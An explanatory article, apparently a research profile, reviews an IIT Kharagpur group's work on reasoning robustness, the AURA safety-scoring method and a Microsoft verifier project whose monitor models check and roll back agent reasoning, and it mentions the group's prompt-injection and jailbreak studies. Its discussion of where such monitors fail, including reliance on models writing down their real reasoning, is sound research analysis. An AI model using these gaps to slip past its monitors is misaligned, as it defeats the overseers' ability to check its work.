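A language model processes text in a series of layers, each containing a block called an MLP that transforms the output of the steps before it. Vashistha and colleagues tested what each block contributes by setting its output to zero, leaving the rest of the model unchanged, and running the test again. They called a layer useful if accuracy fell and harmful if accuracy rose, on the theory that a harmful layer had been supplying a misleading shortcut.

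In Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, switching off layer 2, 9 or 16 lowered accuracy, while switching off any one of seven other layers raised it. Those seven layers reduced accuracy most on conversations where "and" had become "or", and least on those where two things had swapped places.

In a second experiment, Vashistha and colleagues traced where in the model the altered words take effect. They ran the model on both versions of a conversation, copied its internal state at one layer from the altered run into the original run, and measured how much more probable the altered version's answer became. In the example they show, from a version of Phi-3.5-mini further trained on the synthetic set, copying made little difference up to layer 16 and a large difference at layer 17.

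The label "harmful" needs some caution because it applies to any layer whose removal raises accuracy, however slightly. A layer that lowers accuracy on yes/no questions about fruit may be essential for something else. The experiment shows that removing the block helps on this test, but the idea that the block contains a shortcut is a guess about why.

### Against the models of 2026

None of these scores come from today's best models. BERT and RoBERTa are years out of date, and the strongest model in the mathematics study was o1-preview, from 2024. The only closed model in PragWorld was GPT-3.5, which was already old when the paper came out.

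The mathematics study is the most visibly dated, because its first version was titled "Stuck in the Quicksand of Numeracy, Far from AGI Summit", a phrase the later version dropped. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, roughly means AI that can do most things people can.) QbitAI (September 2026), in "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!", reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the revised Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics test run by the research group Epoch AI. The best score when the tier launched in July 2025 was about 5%. Whatever one means by AGI, "stuck" was the wrong description of where mathematical ability was heading.

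A high score on hard problems does not prove consistency on easy ones, though, which is what the tests were meant to check. *Numeracy in Large Language Models*, a survey from August 2026, argues that models still make basic mistakes with numbers despite Olympiad-level results, and that these failures are systemic because models treat numbers as pieces of text, not as quantities. But the survey reviews earlier studies, so its evidence is about the models they tested and can't establish how often the strongest current models make such mistakes.

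The older results suggest that newer and larger models do better. On reformatted mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 35% with GPT-3.5 to 100% with GPT-4o, and in PragWorld the 70-billion-parameter Llama had more than four times the robust accuracy of the smallest Llama. I therefore expect a current frontier model to do far better on all of these tests, but that is an extrapolation. To check it, someone would have to run the same altered questions on current models and count how many complete sets they get right.

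## What does his group at IIT Kharagpur work on, and what has he said about AI safety?

In his research statement on the IIT Kharagpur website, Aditya argues that training does not force models to reason soundly, so tests should go beyond overall accuracy and check logical properties, such as whether a model's answers agree with each other. PragWorld and the altered mathematics questions were tests of this kind. He also wants the results to guide repairs to the models.

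Aditya's research group at IIT Kharagpur is called Tr²AIL, which stands for Trust and Transparency in AI through Logic. On the group's page, he gives its long-term goal as AI systems that can reason outside the laboratory and show users how they reason.

The grants on that page show a move from images towards language models and their safety. An Indian government science board gave an early grant of about 2.6 million rupees for analysing images with rules and data, much like his doctoral work. In 2023 Microsoft gave him and his colleague Animesh Mukherjee about $30,000 to study prompt injection, in which someone slips instructions into the text a model reads. Aditya and Choudhury also co-wrote *Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2024), a study of jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to break its own rules. Pawan Goyal is the main investigator on a larger grant, 10.6 million rupees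 for 2024–26, for using language models in Indian education. The smallest grant was $300 from Toloka AI in 2022 for data about what people can do with everyday objects, a subject that later became the basis of the group's most detailed work on safety.

### Leaving the exact part to a program

A language model can understand a problem and still get the arithmetic or the logic wrong. One remedy is to let the model set up the problem and have a program solve it exactly. *MathSensei* (2024), by Das, Banerjee, Aditya and Kulkarni, applies this idea to mathematics by giving a language model outside tools.

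*LOGICPO* (Vishwanadha, Ghosal and Aditya, 2025) does the same for logic problems. The model translates the problem into first-order logic, a formal language for statements such as "for every x, if x is a cat, then x is an animal". The theorem prover Prover9 then works out whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain.

The translation is the weak point. A model that translates one sentence at a time may write "SAT" in one line and "SAT2016" in another, and the prover then treats the two as unrelated. With GPT-3.5, sentence-by-sentence translation led to the right verdict only 7% of the time, compared with 52% when the model translated whole problems. Most of the sentence-by-sentence translations had syntax errors and would not run.

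To train better translators, Vishwanadha and colleagues started with about 1,000 problems with known answers. Small language models wrote 30 translations of each, and Prover9 ran them. The researchers labelled translations that led to the right verdict as good and the rest as bad. They first trained models to imitate the good translations, then to prefer a good translation over a bad one of the same problem. Their best model, a 14-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, produced 6% more logically correct translations than GPT-4 and 8% fewer syntax errors.

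A wrong translation can still lead to the right verdict. One of the good examples in the paper is about whether the SAT, the American college entrance test, has matched school teaching better since 2016. Prover9 correctly returned "true", but one line of the translation means that everything is an SAT and nothing matches what schools teach. Together with the line about 2016, this implies that nothing was introduced in 2016, which makes the conclusion true for an absurd reason. The method therefore learns partly from right answers reached through unsound reasoning, which is the problem Aditya set out to fix. A filter that checks only the verdict can't catch such cases, though one example doesn't show how common they are.

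### A driver and a text message

John is driving along a busy road when a friend texts him, and an AI assistant suggests that he reply right away. The suggestion is polite and answers the friend, but it encourages John to type while driving, a danger that a filter for harmful words would probably miss. Adak, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025) call this an affordance-based safety risk in *AURA*. An affordance is an action that an object or situation makes possible, and the danger here comes from combining two of them, driving the car and typing on the phone.

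Aditya is the fifth of the six authors of the paper, which came out in August 2025 and appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026. Their method, AURA, works in five steps:

1. A language model writes two answers to a question, each as a list of short reasoning steps.
2. The same model compares the two answers for safety, explains what is wrong with them and writes a better one.
3. With all of that added to its prompt, the model writes up to eight new answers.
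4. A second model, AffordRanker, gives each step of each answer a score for coherence (whether it follows from the earlier steps) and a score for safety.
5. AURA adds the two scores for each step, averages the sums over the whole answer, and picks the answer with the highest average.

AffordRanker is a process reward model, a model that scores each step of a chain of reasoning and not only the final answer. For an answer *R* with *t* steps, the formula is:

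$$\text{reward}(R) = \frac{1}{t}\sum_{j=1}^{t}\left(E_{pc}^{(j)} + E_{av}^{(j)}\right)$$

Here *E_pc* is the coherence score of step *j* and *E_av* is its safety score. Adak and colleagues also use these symbols for error flags in their training data, where 1 marks a mistake. If the symbols meant error flags here, the formula would pick the worst answer, so they must be scores, with higher numbers for better steps.

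Suppose AURA has to choose between two answers for John, A and B, with three steps each. The numbers are invented.

| Step | Coherence | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1. The friend is waiting for a reply. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| A2. A short text takes only a few seconds. | 0.9 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| A3. Text back now. | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| B1. The friend is waiting for a reply. | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| B2. Typing would take John's eyes off the road. | 0.8 | 0.9 | 1.7 |
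| B3. Pull over, then text back. | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.9 |

Answer A averages 1.33 and answer B averages 1.80, so AURA picks B.

Averaging can hide a dangerous step among good ones. For example, a seven-step answer might have six perfect steps, worth 2 each, and one coherent but completely unsafe step, worth 1. Its average would be 13/7, or about 1.86, so it would beat the safe answer B. Scoring each answer by its worst step would avoid this.

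### How well AURA works

To train AffordRanker, Adak and colleagues built a collection of about 2,550 situations, 7,500 questions and 15,000 step-by-step answers. In one situation a driver reaches for the radio as the car drifts into the opposite lane, and the question is how he can adjust the radio while driving. GPT-4o labelled every step for coherence and safety, and a language model checked the labels.

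The labels don't clearly separate encouraging a danger from warning about it. GPT-4o was instructed to flag any step that "introduces or implies a risk". In one example, a step that warns of tripping over an extension cord is flagged for danger, though a helpful assistant ought to give that warning. A scorer trained on such labels might mark down step B2 above for mentioning the danger of typing.

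AffordRanker had an F1 of 0.82 for safety on test steps from the same collection, half of them safe and half unsafe. The best competing model scored 0.65. But the competitors had not trained on this collection, and GPT-4o's labels were treated as the correct answers, so the test partly measures how well AffordRanker learned to agree with GPT-4o.

The next test was whether AURA makes a model's answers safer. The "safety rate" below is the share of answers that another language model judged at least as safe as the collection's reference answers.

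| Model | Alone | AURA, 2 samples | AURA, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.18 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| InternLM3-8B | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.41 |

These are large gains, but Adak and colleagues report that 45% of the steps in the collection carry a safety flag, so an answer can match the reference and still contain a dangerous step. A rate of 0.71 therefore does not mean that 71% of the answers were safe.

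Most of the gain depends on combining the self-critique with the scoring. Averaged over the five models, the safety rate was 0.22 for the models alone, 0.26 with AffordRanker but no self-critique, and 0.38 with self-critique alone. With both and eight samples, it reached 0.65. This is probably because AffordRanker can only choose among the answers it gets, so if none of them is safe, AURA still returns an unsafe one. The self-critique probably adds more safe answers to choose from.

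AURA also reduced harmful answers in conversations designed to draw them out of a model over several turns. The share of harmful answers, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 17% to 9% on one set of these conversations and from 18% to 10% on another.

The best evidence comes from human raters, so it doesn't depend on a language model's opinion. Five raters compared 100 pairs of answers, one from a model alone and one from the same model with AURA and eight samples. They judged AURA's answer safer in 81% of the comparisons and mostly agreed with each other. But the raters judged only which answer was safer, and the self-critique prompt also tells the model to focus strictly on safety, so AURA could have made the answers less useful without the comparison showing it.

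AffordRanker makes more mistakes when a question implies harm. It was wrong in fewer than 12% of cases when the question had an ordinary goal, but in over 16% when it implied damage to property and over 28% when it implied physical harm. It missed the danger of hiking on an exposed ridge during a thunderstorm. It also did poorly on cases where people do two things at once, such as glancing at a phone while driving, which is similar to the paper's opening example.

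All five models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. A stronger model might detect more of these dangers unaided and benefit less from AURA, or it might write better critiques and benefit more. AURA also takes a lot of computation, since with eight samples the model writes two first answers, a critique and eight new answers instead of a single answer.

### Agentic Verifiers

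AURA chooses among completed answers, but Aditya's current project with Microsoft aims to intervene earlier. A verifier is a program or model that checks whether an output, or a step towards it, has a required property. Microsoft Research's project page *Agentic Verifiers*, posted on 4 December 2025, describes verifiers that can interrupt a model at any point while it is writing. A monitor model checks each reasoning step against properties set in advance. If a step fails, the system goes back to the point before the error and corrects it. The project covers commonsense, medical and legal reasoning, and the team plans to release its verifiers publicly.

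Aditya is a principal investigator on the project. He works with two other academics, Sourangshu Bhattacharya of IIT Kharagpur and Uma Satya Ranjan of IIT Jammu, and three researchers from Microsoft's Indian lab. According to the department's newsletter at IIT Kharagpur, the project received $206,000 in Microsoft cloud computing credit and $20,000 in cash, far more than his earlier Microsoft grant.

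In September 2026 the project page still listed no papers, so it has no results for judging the verifiers. Aditya co-wrote *AFGNN*, an April 2026 paper listed by Microsoft Research, but it is about finding code that misuses programming interfaces.

The project's three Microsoft researchers have published a closely related system with other colleagues, not including Aditya. It gives a good idea of what such a verifier can guarantee. *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026) starts from a written policy, such as a phone company's rules for its support staff. A language model turns each rule into a small checking program. While an AI agent works on a task, a copy of the agent regularly extracts the facts that the programs need, such as the account due to receive a refund. If a program finds a violation, the system discards what the agent wrote after that point and gives the agent an explanation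 of the error. After five failed corrections it gives no answer, whereas AURA always returns one. With this system, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model completed 87% of a set of telephone-support tasks, up from 32%.

### What "provably safe" can mean

The Microsoft project's full title refers to "provably safe" reasoning, which is a realistic aim for some properties. For example, if a refund must go to the account that paid, a program can compare the two account numbers and block the refund if they differ. In one version of interwhen, a computer also checks a proof that each program matches the formal statement of its rule in every possible case.

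Even then, the proof covers only part of the system. The language model that reads out the account number may misread it, and Bhat and colleagues explicitly exclude such errors from their guarantee. A person still has to check that the formal rule matches what the company intended. A refund to the right account can still be a mistake if the customer was never owed one and no rule covers that case.

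Medicine and law also contain rules of this kind. Arithmetic can settle whether a dose is below the stated maximum for a patient's weight, or whether someone filed an appeal within thirty days. But experts can disagree about whether a treatment is right for a frail patient, or whether a driver took reasonable care. No formal statement completely captures these judgements, so a system can't prove that its answers are correct. A trained model can estimate what experts would decide, but it can't guarantee the result. AffordRanker is a model of this type, and it has an error rate of over 28% on questions about physical harm.

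*Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains* (2026) describes a system that makes the same division. Logical rules check whatever a program can decide for certain, and only that part comes with formal guarantees. For open-ended text, the system combines rules with neural networks, which involves a trade-off between accuracy and speed. If Agentic Verifiers takes the same approach, "provably safe" will apply only to the rules it can state formally, and not to the hardest medical and legal questions.

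Any system that checks reasoning steps also depends on the model writing down its real reasoning. Adak and colleagues cite research that describes this visibility as both essential and fragile.

### His public statements on safety

Aditya's public statements about trust in AI mostly concern reliability. On his homepage he writes that AI systems fit for deployment should be able to reason with knowledge "that is commonplace to humans". In April 2023 he gave a talk called "AI Progress & Hype under the lens of Reasoning" at Ashoka University. In June 2024 he spoke at Saarland University about language models' lack of reasoning ability and the promise of neuro-symbolic methods, and the talk's title also mentioned the pitfalls of both. *Session on Reasoning* (Fan and Natarajan, 2026), a page from Microsoft Research India's academic summit, lists him on a panel about the progress and pitfalls of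 AI that handles several kinds of data, such as text and images.

His homepage, his group's page and his research statement do not discuss catastrophic risk, AI regulation or a pause in AI development. His research doesn't imply a position on these issues either, since both supporters and opponents of a pause can want better verifiers.
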